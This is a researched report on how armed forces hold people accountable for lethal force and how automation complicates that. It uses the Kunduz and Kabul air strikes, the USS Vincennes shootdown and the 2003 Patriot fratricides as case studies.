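# Accountability for lethal and nuclear decisions delegated to automated systems

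## How armed forces hold people to account for the use of force

Armed forces give people authority to kill and then, to varying degrees, make them answer for how they used it. A commander who orders an air strike on the wrong building may have to explain the order to an investigating officer, lose the command, miss the next promotion or, rarely, stand trial. Militaries now hand parts of such decisions to software. Some programs sift sensor data and propose targets for a person to approve, and some weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Nuclear forces have relied on automated warning systems since the Cold War. Engineers can examine, correct or switch off these systems, but the systems have no rank, pension or liberty to lose. How much that matters depends on how the prospect of losing those things affects people's decisions now, so this report first describes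 the existing arrangements for people.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he did. The forum, which may be a superior officer, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can question him and judge his answer, and the actor may face consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens calls this accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, which is a general willingness to act openly and fairly. An army can pride itself on being open and fair even if no forum can make its members answer for what they did.

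The definition requires that a sanction be possible, whether or not one follows. A court that acquits an officer has still held him to account. When a press office publishes video of a strike, that is not accountability, because nobody there has to answer questions or risks a penalty. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which works through explanation afterwards, from control, which directs conduct in advance through orders and rules of engagement.

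A person can cause a harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame. A targeting program can likewise cause a death, but this does not settle whether the person who approved the target deserves blame or owes anyone an explanation. He may well owe an explanation even if he is blameless.

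In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who was responsible for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what he contributed. Bovens thinks individual accountability is the most morally defensible, but it also requires the most evidence about who did what.

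### Criminal trials

The court-martial, a criminal trial inside the armed forces, is their most severe means of holding people to account. American service members are subject to their own criminal code, the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Elsea and Gaffney (2020) note in *Military Courts-Martial Under the Military Justice Act of 2016* that the Supreme Court regards military justice as a system separate from the civilian courts, in which discipline is arguably as important as liberty.

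Anyone subject to the code can bring charges, but a senior commander has traditionally decided whether they go to trial. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided this for murder, manslaughter and some other grave offences. The commander still decides for lesser charges that might follow a bad strike, such as dereliction of duty. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A convicted officer can be imprisoned and lose their commission, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2016) lists death among the penalties for certain offences.

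Trials over battlefield decisions are rare, partly because of what the law permits. The law of armed conflict (which covers distinguishing civilians, proportionality and precautions) allows an attack on a military target that will also kill civilians, provided the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A civilian death alone is therefore not evidence of a crime, and an honest, reasonable mistake is usually not a crime either. The American military also prefers to bring ordinary charges such as murder rather than war crimes charges. The law review article *Strengthening American War Crimes Accountability* criticizes this preference and proposes adding command responsibility to US military criminal law. Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

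International courts serve as a backup to national ones. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague can act on a referral from a member state or the UN Security Council, or on his own initiative if judges agree. The standard is again proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. But the court cannot take a case that a state is genuinely dealing with, and the United States has never joined the court.

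### Reprimand, relief and rank

Far more often, the armed forces impose consequences through personnel administration. A superior can issue a written reprimand, which may stay in the officer's permanent file, where every later promotion board will see it. A commander can also impose nonjudicial punishment, a summary procedure for minor offences with penalties such as lost pay. The Army requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for nonjudicial punishment, while the Navy requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the offence more likely happened than not.

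Superiors can relieve an officer of command, which means removing him from his post, when they lose confidence in him. This requires no trial or proof of an offence, and the public announcement often gives no reason beyond the loss of confidence. A ship's captain can be relieved for something the crew did while he was asleep.

A service can also keep an officer's name off a promotion list, and the Senate must confirm promotions to the more senior ranks. At retirement, the civilian secretary who heads the service decides the highest rank in which the officer served satisfactorily. A general who is retired at a lower rank draws a smaller pension. These penalties are far milder than prison, but they are so much easier to impose that an ambitious officer has reason to think about them more often than about a court-martial.

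### Investigations

All of these measures depend on somebody finding out what happened. The *DOD Law of War Manual* (2015) sets out the policy of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A unit commander who learns of a reportable incident must report it immediately, and a thorough investigation must follow. An incident is reportable if there is only credible information that it potentially involves a war crime or another violation of the law of war, according to a memorandum by Paul Ney (2020), then the department's general counsel.

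In the usual administrative inquiry, a commander appoints an officer to collect statements and records and to make findings on a preponderance of the evidence. The officer then makes recommendations to the commander, but the inquiry itself does not impose punishment.

The process is weakest at the start, because the command whose strike is in question has the duty to report it. Partly for this reason, the Pentagon has inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can act on a complaint, at the request of Congress or on their own initiative, though they too can only make recommendations. In November 2021 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General warned that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, might not be reporting all potential violations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, noted in 2024 that the *New York Times*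 had separately found deficiencies in how the military reported alleged violations after strikes.

### Legislatures and the press

Political forums apply no standard of proof. A congressional committee can open an inquiry whenever its majority wants one and can compel witnesses to appear, while a newspaper needs a source for its story. Neither can convict anybody, but ministers may lose office and officers may lose their careers. Bovens also counts a reputation ruined by publicity among the consequences that make a relationship one of accountability.

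Sometimes the military investigates and holds trials only because outsiders press it to. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, and the Army announced a victory over enemy troops. A year later Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress. The Army then investigated, and the reporter Seymour Hersh made the story public. A court-martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, of murder. The Army dropped the charges against the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, then reduced him by one rank and took back a medal.

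### A German contrast

Germany has no standing military criminal courts. Civilian prosecutors investigate soldiers and civilian judges try them, so a commander has no say over whether a subordinate faces criminal trial. Separate service courts handle discipline, with penalties that include demotion and removal from the service.

In September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel, called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The bombs killed around a hundred people, many of them civilians. German federal prosecutors closed their case against Klein in 2010, concluding that he had believed only insurgents were present. The armed forces found no breach of discipline and later promoted him to general. But Franz Josef Jung, who was defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from the cabinet, and Germany's most senior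 general lost his post, both over the failure to pass on information about civilian deaths to the people entitled to it.

An independent prosecutor did not make a conviction more likely in this case. The people who lost their jobs lost them for how they handled the account of the bombing afterwards, not for the decision to bomb.

### How a consequence works before the event

People are held to account after they act, but Bovens points out that officials anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct beforehand. An officer planning a strike might ask for another pass over the site, call the lawyer, or write down why he believes the building is a command post. He will do so only if he thinks someone is likely to find out and object, and if he has time to think about it. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Chris Jenks describes Project Convergence, a 2020 US Army exercise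 in which four AI algorithms and new networks helped cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

Expecting to be held to account can also make decisions worse. An officer who must answer for every civilian death, but seldom for holding fire, has a reason to hold fire even when an attack would be lawful and his own troops need it. Bovens describes a similar problem in civilian government, where too much scrutiny turns agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. People who fear the body that will judge them also have a motive to hide information from it, as happened at My Lai.

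Officers also have a reason to defer to recommendations. An officer who overrides one and gets it wrong has no one else to blame, whereas one who follows it can point to the lawyer, the superior or the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, also makes officers more likely to defer to software, even when they do not fear blame. An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether an officer deferred because of this bias or to avoid blame.

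### From decision support to autonomous weapons

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people debating the subject should name the system they mean. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* distinguishes two types that give people a larger role: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and human-supervised weapons, which an operator can override. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop an action.

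| System | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence processing | Combines sensor data and flags objects | Judges what they are and what to do |
| Target recommendation | Proposes a target, perhaps with a plan of attack | Approves or rejects (in the loop) |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Engages the target | Selects the target (in the loop) |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks | Watches and can override (on the loop) |
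| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks | Activates it and sets limits beforehand |

In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) doubts that accountability steadily declines towards the bottom of the table. He thinks responsibility for a joint decision by a person and a machine may sometimes be harder to apportion than responsibility for launching a fully autonomous weapon, which somebody plainly chose to launch. He says a human in the loop does not assure accountability. Users cannot detect some machine errors, so blaming them for the result would be unreasonable, and designers who acted in good faith did not know of the fault either. A false detection early on can also pass through several later decisions, each made by someone who had no means of catching it. This leaves an accountability gap, a wrongful harm for which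 no person can fairly or lawfully answer. Philosophers often call it a responsibility gap.

Jenks questions whether automated weapons create a new accountability problem. He imagines a pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. He notes that investigations of purely human errors in combat often fail to pinpoint responsibility, and that people tolerate this. If nobody could have foreseen the machine's error, nobody would be criminally liable for it, which is roughly how the law treats human mistakes. Holland Michel agrees that present systems of accountability are deeply imperfect, but he wants militaries to raise the standard for everyone. He adds that even when a weapon reduces civilian deaths, fewer people can be answerable for the deaths it causes.

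Jenks's comparison is persuasive for criminal law but less so for other forms of accountability. Relief of command has never required proof that the officer could have foreseen the particular error, so a navy could remove a captain for what the ship's software did, just as it can for what the crew did. Whether a navy should do so is a harder question. Removing captains for software errors would keep somebody's career at stake, but it could also produce what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where an operator takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

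### Four questions

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns against assuming that accountability stays with the human after automation. Whether anyone is accountable has to be established case by case, and the same four questions apply to each case below.

1. Who had to explain the decision, and to whom? A superior officer, a prosecutor and a parliamentary committee want different things from the same person.
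2. What could the forum find out? Software may leave a fuller log than a tired crew does, and still no usable reason for the choice.
3. What consequence followed, and for whom? It may have landed on the person who decided, on someone above or below him, on the organisation, or on nobody.
4. Did the prospect of a consequence bear on the decision? The evidence here is usually the thinnest. Officers seldom write down that the thought of an inquiry changed their minds, and those who had no time to think of one leave no record of that either.

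## The mistaken US air strikes on Kunduz (2015) and Kabul (2021)

American air strikes in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021 killed civilians whom US forces had mistaken for enemies. People chose both targets, and neither strike involved an autonomous weapon. The military penalised sixteen people for the Kunduz strike and nobody for the Kabul strike.

### How a gunship came to attack a hospital

The Taliban captured the city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in two days later and held a police compound. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in the city and sent its coordinates to several American headquarters. At least 35 people received the coordinates before the American air strike on the hospital, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans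 Frontieres* (2016). The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year.

On the night of 2 October, Afghan troops were preparing to clear a different site, an Afghan intelligence compound that they believed the Taliban held. An AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, took off 69 minutes early to support the Americans, so its crew missed the usual briefing. Headquarters emailed the crew the no-strike list, but the email never arrived, and then a communications system on the aircraft failed. Over Kunduz the crew took evasive action against a threat from the ground, which made it harder for them to locate targets precisely.

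The American ground commander sent the crew the coordinates of the intelligence compound through a controller, the soldier who talks to aircraft. The coordinates seemed to fall in the middle of a field, so the crew looked for a likely building and found a large complex about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the right place. The commander could not see the complex, so he asked the Afghans, and within seconds the controller told the crew that it was. When the navigator reported nine men walking about, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the men were therefore hostile.

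The crew nearly caught the mistake. After the aircraft moved directly over the city, one of them re-entered the coordinates, and this time the sensor pointed at the correct compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. The navigator asked the controller to describe the target. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which fitted the hospital well enough that the crew went back to watching it. Automation bias would have helped them, because the instruments were right and the crew relied instead on a vague description from people who could not see the target. The earlier reading had, however, given the crew some reason to distrust the instruments.

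The controller then asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghan troops. A sensor operator complained to his colleagues that the controller was "being very vague". About 25 minutes later the controller requested the attack and gave the ground commander's initials to show who had authorised it. When the crew asked which rule of engagement applied, he said self-defence. The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds over half an hour. MSF staff began alerting American officials at 2:19. Staff at one headquarters realised by 2:25 that the target was the hospital, but the order to cease fire came only at 2:38. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the figure to 42.

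The initials let anyone who reviewed the strike know whose decision it was. The crew's repeated questions look like the caution this practice should encourage. Yet they fired once they had a name and a rule, although their own sensors showed nobody under attack. The transcript doesn't show whether the answers reassured them about the target or only about who would be held responsible for the strike.

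### What the investigators could establish

Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the inquiry, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They could check the testimony against the aircraft's recordings. The ground commander said he had believed that an Afghan convoy was halted under fire near the target. The video showed the convoy about nine kilometres away and not under fire. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan called his account "internally inconsistent, implausible, and contradicted" by other evidence.

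The report also states that a person whose name is redacted, evidently the ground commander, "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by authorising an offensive strike when he had authority only for self-defence. The investigators found that the crew had breached the law of armed conflict because they never identified a lawful target and did not take feasible precautions, even though they were not short of time or fuel.

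The investigators could not work out which Afghan had supplied the description of the target. One journalist suggested that Afghan forces might have deliberately misled the Americans because the hospital treated Taliban fighters. The legal note *U.S. Department of Defense Releases Report of Investigation* (2016) points out that the military's report does not mention this possibility.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, ordered the inquiry and decided which of its findings to accept. He accepted those about the ground commander and the crew but rejected several more general ones as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. MSF had told his headquarters, among others, where the hospital was, so he was partly judging his own organisation.

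### Sixteen penalties and no trial

One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan. Seven people received letters of reprimand, six had to attend counselling and two took retraining courses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). One of the sixteen people disciplined was a two-star general, PBS reported. Boards also reviewed whether three aircrew members should keep their flight certification. The military withheld all the names, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether any of these careers ended early. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that a reprimand can limit promotion and that the services could go further and discharge people.

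General Joseph Votel, who decided some of the cases, explained that nobody would stand trial because an unintentional act falls outside "the realm of being considered a war crime" (*'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike*, 2016). Central Command added that the commanders had considered mitigating factors such as the equipment failures. Doctors Without Borders disagreed, arguing that an attack can be a grave breach of the law of armed conflict even if nobody intended to hit a hospital.

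Lawyers disagree about what state of mind a war crime requires, but a court-martial did not depend on settling this. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty and disobedience of orders, neither of which requires an intention to attack a hospital. The investigators had concluded that an officer knowingly exceeded his authority, which seems a natural basis for such a charge. The commanders were free to choose administrative penalties instead, but their public reasons explain the lack of war crimes charges much better than the decision to bring no charges at all.

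### The drone strike in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and around 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, American officials looking for a second bomber followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

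A strike cell, a group that directs air strikes from an operations centre, tracked him from Qatar. Its commander was on the ground in Kabul and decided to fire, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed the child at the time.

The military at first said that it had destroyed a car full of explosives. Its own analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes, while officials were publicly saying they had "no indications" of any, according to Common Dreams, which cites a later *New York Times* investigation. The Pentagon admitted the mistake only about a week after the *Times* used video evidence to challenge its account, according to a *Times* article archived by News Sniffer.

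Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike, interviewed 29 people, and found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his diagnosis, "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". By this he meant mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. He recommended changes to procedure and left discipline to senior commanders. The New York Times' *No U.S. Troops Will Be Punished for Deadly Kabul Strike* reported that two of those commanders recommended no punishment and that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December.

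### Similar explanations, different outcomes

The official accounts of both strikes describe an honest mistake that grew out of many smaller errors by many people. The Pentagon treated this as a reason to penalise nobody for Kabul, but a similar account of Kunduz accompanied sixteen penalties, ranging from loss of command to retraining. These penalties come fairly close to the individual accountability that Bovens prefers. The number of people involved therefore cannot by itself explain why nobody was penalised for Kabul.

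A better explanation for the difference in treatment is that the Kunduz investigators found that rules had been broken, while Said found no violations in the Kabul strike. Both strikes were carried out as self-defence, but video from the aircraft that fired at Kunduz showed that there was no attack to defend against. Said accepted that the Kabul strike team sincerely believed a bomb was on its way, and concluded that they had taken prudent measures to protect civilians. If he was right, the difference is defensible.

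Outsiders cannot check whether he was right, because his report is classified and the Pentagon published only a short summary. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that the facts established by journalists instead suggested a failure to take all feasible steps to protect civilians, and that the summary did not justify clearing everyone of criminal recklessness or negligence. Parts of a separate Central Command investigation came out in January 2023, after the journalist Azmat Khan sued for them. By contrast, readers of the Kunduz report can follow the errors nearly minute by minute, despite its many deletions, and can disagree with the generals about what discipline those errors deserved.

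Even if Said was right about the law, whether everyone should have kept their posts was a separate question. Austin and his commanders could still have relieved someone of command after the Kabul strike, but chose not to.

Neither inquiry produced evidence that the prospect of being held accountable restrained anyone. That prospect usually gives officers a reason to hold fire, but in Kabul it may have encouraged the strike, though this is only a guess about motive. Three days after the airport bombing, an officer who let a second bomber through would have faced far harsher questions than one who fired on the evidence he had.

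### What the casualty files record

Kunduz and Kabul both attracted worldwide attention, so they are poor guides to what usually happens. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) provides a broader sample. Khan and the *New York Times* used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that its strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

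| In the 1,311 assessments | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings of wrongdoing or records of discipline | 0 |
| Possible violations of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Visits by investigators to the site of a strike | 1 |
| Cases with interviews of survivors or witnesses | 2 |
| Condolence payments | Fewer than 12 |

A later inquiry could have led to a penalty that these records do not mention, because they are first-stage assessments and many are partly redacted. A credible report also does not imply that anyone did wrong, since the law permits some civilian deaths. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians had walked into the target area after the weapon was on its way. A Central Command spokesman told the *Times* that an honest mistake based on the best available information was not in itself a cause for discipline.

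The figures on investigations are more troubling, because without an investigation nobody can tell an honest mistake from a careless one. The assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases, or at most 25 of the 216. The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. In January 2017 an air strike in Mosul killed 16 civilians, and the military dismissed the report of their deaths after reviewing 82 seconds of video that showed no civilian bodies. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the *Times*.

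### Is this too weak a standard for machines?

One could conclude that human accountability is too weak to serve as a standard for automated systems. If people who bomb the wrong house are almost never punished, letting software choose targets would seem to give up very little. The argument has some force. Objecting to autonomous weapons on the ground that commanders are normally punished for their mistakes assumes a system that the United States has not had.

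But the argument bases its standard on what militaries did and ignores what their own rules required. The Pentagon's rules already call for prompt reports and thorough investigations. The casualty files are evidence of widespread failure to meet that requirement, and that precedent would not make a similar failure by a machine's operators any more acceptable. Kunduz also shows that the existing system can work quite well when commanders assign generals and a large staff to a case. As Jenks says, inquiries into human error often fail to pinpoint responsibility, but the Kunduz inquiry attributed specific failings to the ground commander, the navigator and several headquarters.

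People can also take responsibility before anybody investigates. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all indicated enemy fighters. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His willingness to answer for the decision had not made it any better, and he concedes that software flagging contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome. He still argues that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat.

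### Changes without punishment

The case for inquiry without punishment rests on what the military changed afterwards. After Kunduz it retrained more than 9,000 personnel on the rules of engagement and began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). It also gave MSF a direct line to the American command centre in Afghanistan, made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Preloading the list fixes a fault that contributed directly to the attack and that a court-martial would not have fixed.

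None of this could have saved Ahmadi, whose car was not on any list. In both strikes, people decided early what they were looking at and then explained away the signs that they were wrong. Khan found the same pattern repeatedly in the files from Iraq and Syria. She also found that only a quarter of the assessments included any further review, recommendations or lessons, and that the forms' few fields for causes and lessons were mostly empty or redacted. A researcher who tried to analyse the assessments together for a 2018 Pentagon study told the *Times* that almost all of his findings had been cut from it.

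In January 2022, after the Kabul strike and the *Times* series, Austin ordered the Pentagon to address these problems. That August it published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and share lessons, and placed specialists in civilian harm at the major commands. It called for measures against misidentification, including people whose job is to challenge the assumptions behind a strike. It also called for a common database and for inquiries that draw more on information from outside the military. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. Commanders still made the decisions about discipline. The second Trump administration later cut the programme.

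The casualty files give some reason to doubt the argument, often made by supporters of inquiry without punishment, that people speak more openly when they have less to fear. An analyst who recorded strike footage told Khan that superior officers would often have the cameras turned elsewhere when "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target". The available records of that campaign contain no disciplinary action. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that officers may hide mistakes to protect their own or their unit's reputation even when formal penalties are very unlikely. If so, removing punishment would not be enough to get the truth from them. An inquiry would still need recordings that the people under investigation cannot switch off or redirect, and investigators from outside their command.

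## Automated air defence errors on the Vincennes (1988) and with Patriot (2003)

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the flight second by second, so investigators could check the crew's testimony against the recording. The instruments had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew had misread the data. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, the computer reported an incoming enemy missile that did not exist, and the crew believed it.

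### How Aegis and its crew divided the work

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, combines a long-range radar with computers that can track many ships and aircraft at once. When Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, Aegis gave it a track number and measured its course, speed and altitude, but did not determine what kind of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to do that. Identifying aircraft was the job of the crew in the combat information centre, the room from which they fought the ship. The ship could fire its missiles only if the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key.

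The crew identified aircraft partly by their transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout its flight, but the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport, but the instrument that sent the queries did not follow the aircraft automatically and kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply to the ship from a military aircraft parked there. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and most of the others in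 the room accepted the identification.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought he might have been unconsciously fitting the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console, which also showed the aircraft climbing. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men he worked with.

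| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II, the code of an Iranian F-14 |
| Altitude at firing | About 13,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off the usual line and turning to attack |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books fell off the desks. The large screens he was watching could not show altitude. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off until the aircraft was about ten miles away. It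 had not answered repeated radio warnings, though its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the distress frequency. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it to be no threat.

### What the recordings settled

Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour and had left the civilian corridor. After Rear Admiral William Fogarty finished his inquiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that all three statements were wrong. Fogarty's team also explained why several crew members misremembered the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet, which was its height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

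Analysts could not recover from the recordings what Rogers and the two senior officers beside him had done at their consoles, so they knew what data the ship held but not what those three had looked at. Fogarty's published report omits that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, which Crowe acknowledged on American television in 1992.

### A censure that lasted two weeks

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no action against anyone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed about Rogers but sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told Rogers. Crist thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

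Crowe thought the error probably made no difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also objected to the letter because such letters are supposed to be private and not affect an officer's career, and the publicity had made that impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on 19 August, two weeks after Crist reported issuing it.

Rogers kept his command until 1989. The Navy then awarded him the Legion of Merit for his service as captain of the Vincennes, with a citation that did not mention the airliner. President Reagan expressed deep regret to Iran, but the United States never formally apologised, and Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States, the only party to bear a material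 cost, agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

The prospect of being held accountable may have pushed Rogers towards firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed and reprimanded the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship. Fogarty listed the Stark among the factors in Rogers's decision, but his report does not show whether Rogers was thinking of the dead sailors or of the captain's career. Other captains could now compare what had happened to the two men, and holding fire looked much more dangerous for a career than firing.

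### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch (a human "in the loop"). In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic suited a nuclear attack but was too brittle for the crowded lower sky, where the computer could easily misidentify objects.

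The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, and crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley says the experience made the Army complacent. In 1992 he urged the people developing the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, without success.

### The Tornado

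On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's findings. Programmers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, making the criteria so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder also did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

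The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules of engagement and launched a missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator. Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, but in the British account people decided to fire, so the decisive automated step in this case seems to have been the classification. The board also calls the battery "autonomous", meaning only that it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

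The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on spotting false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

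On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. But the launchers had been on standby and the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed them to fire without a further order. He either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

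### Why crews trusted it

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 Patriot units in operation, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The panel found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

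The Army asked Hawley to study the losses, and he similarly concluded that it had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. A general described the crews' work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had an interest in showing that his earlier warnings were right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

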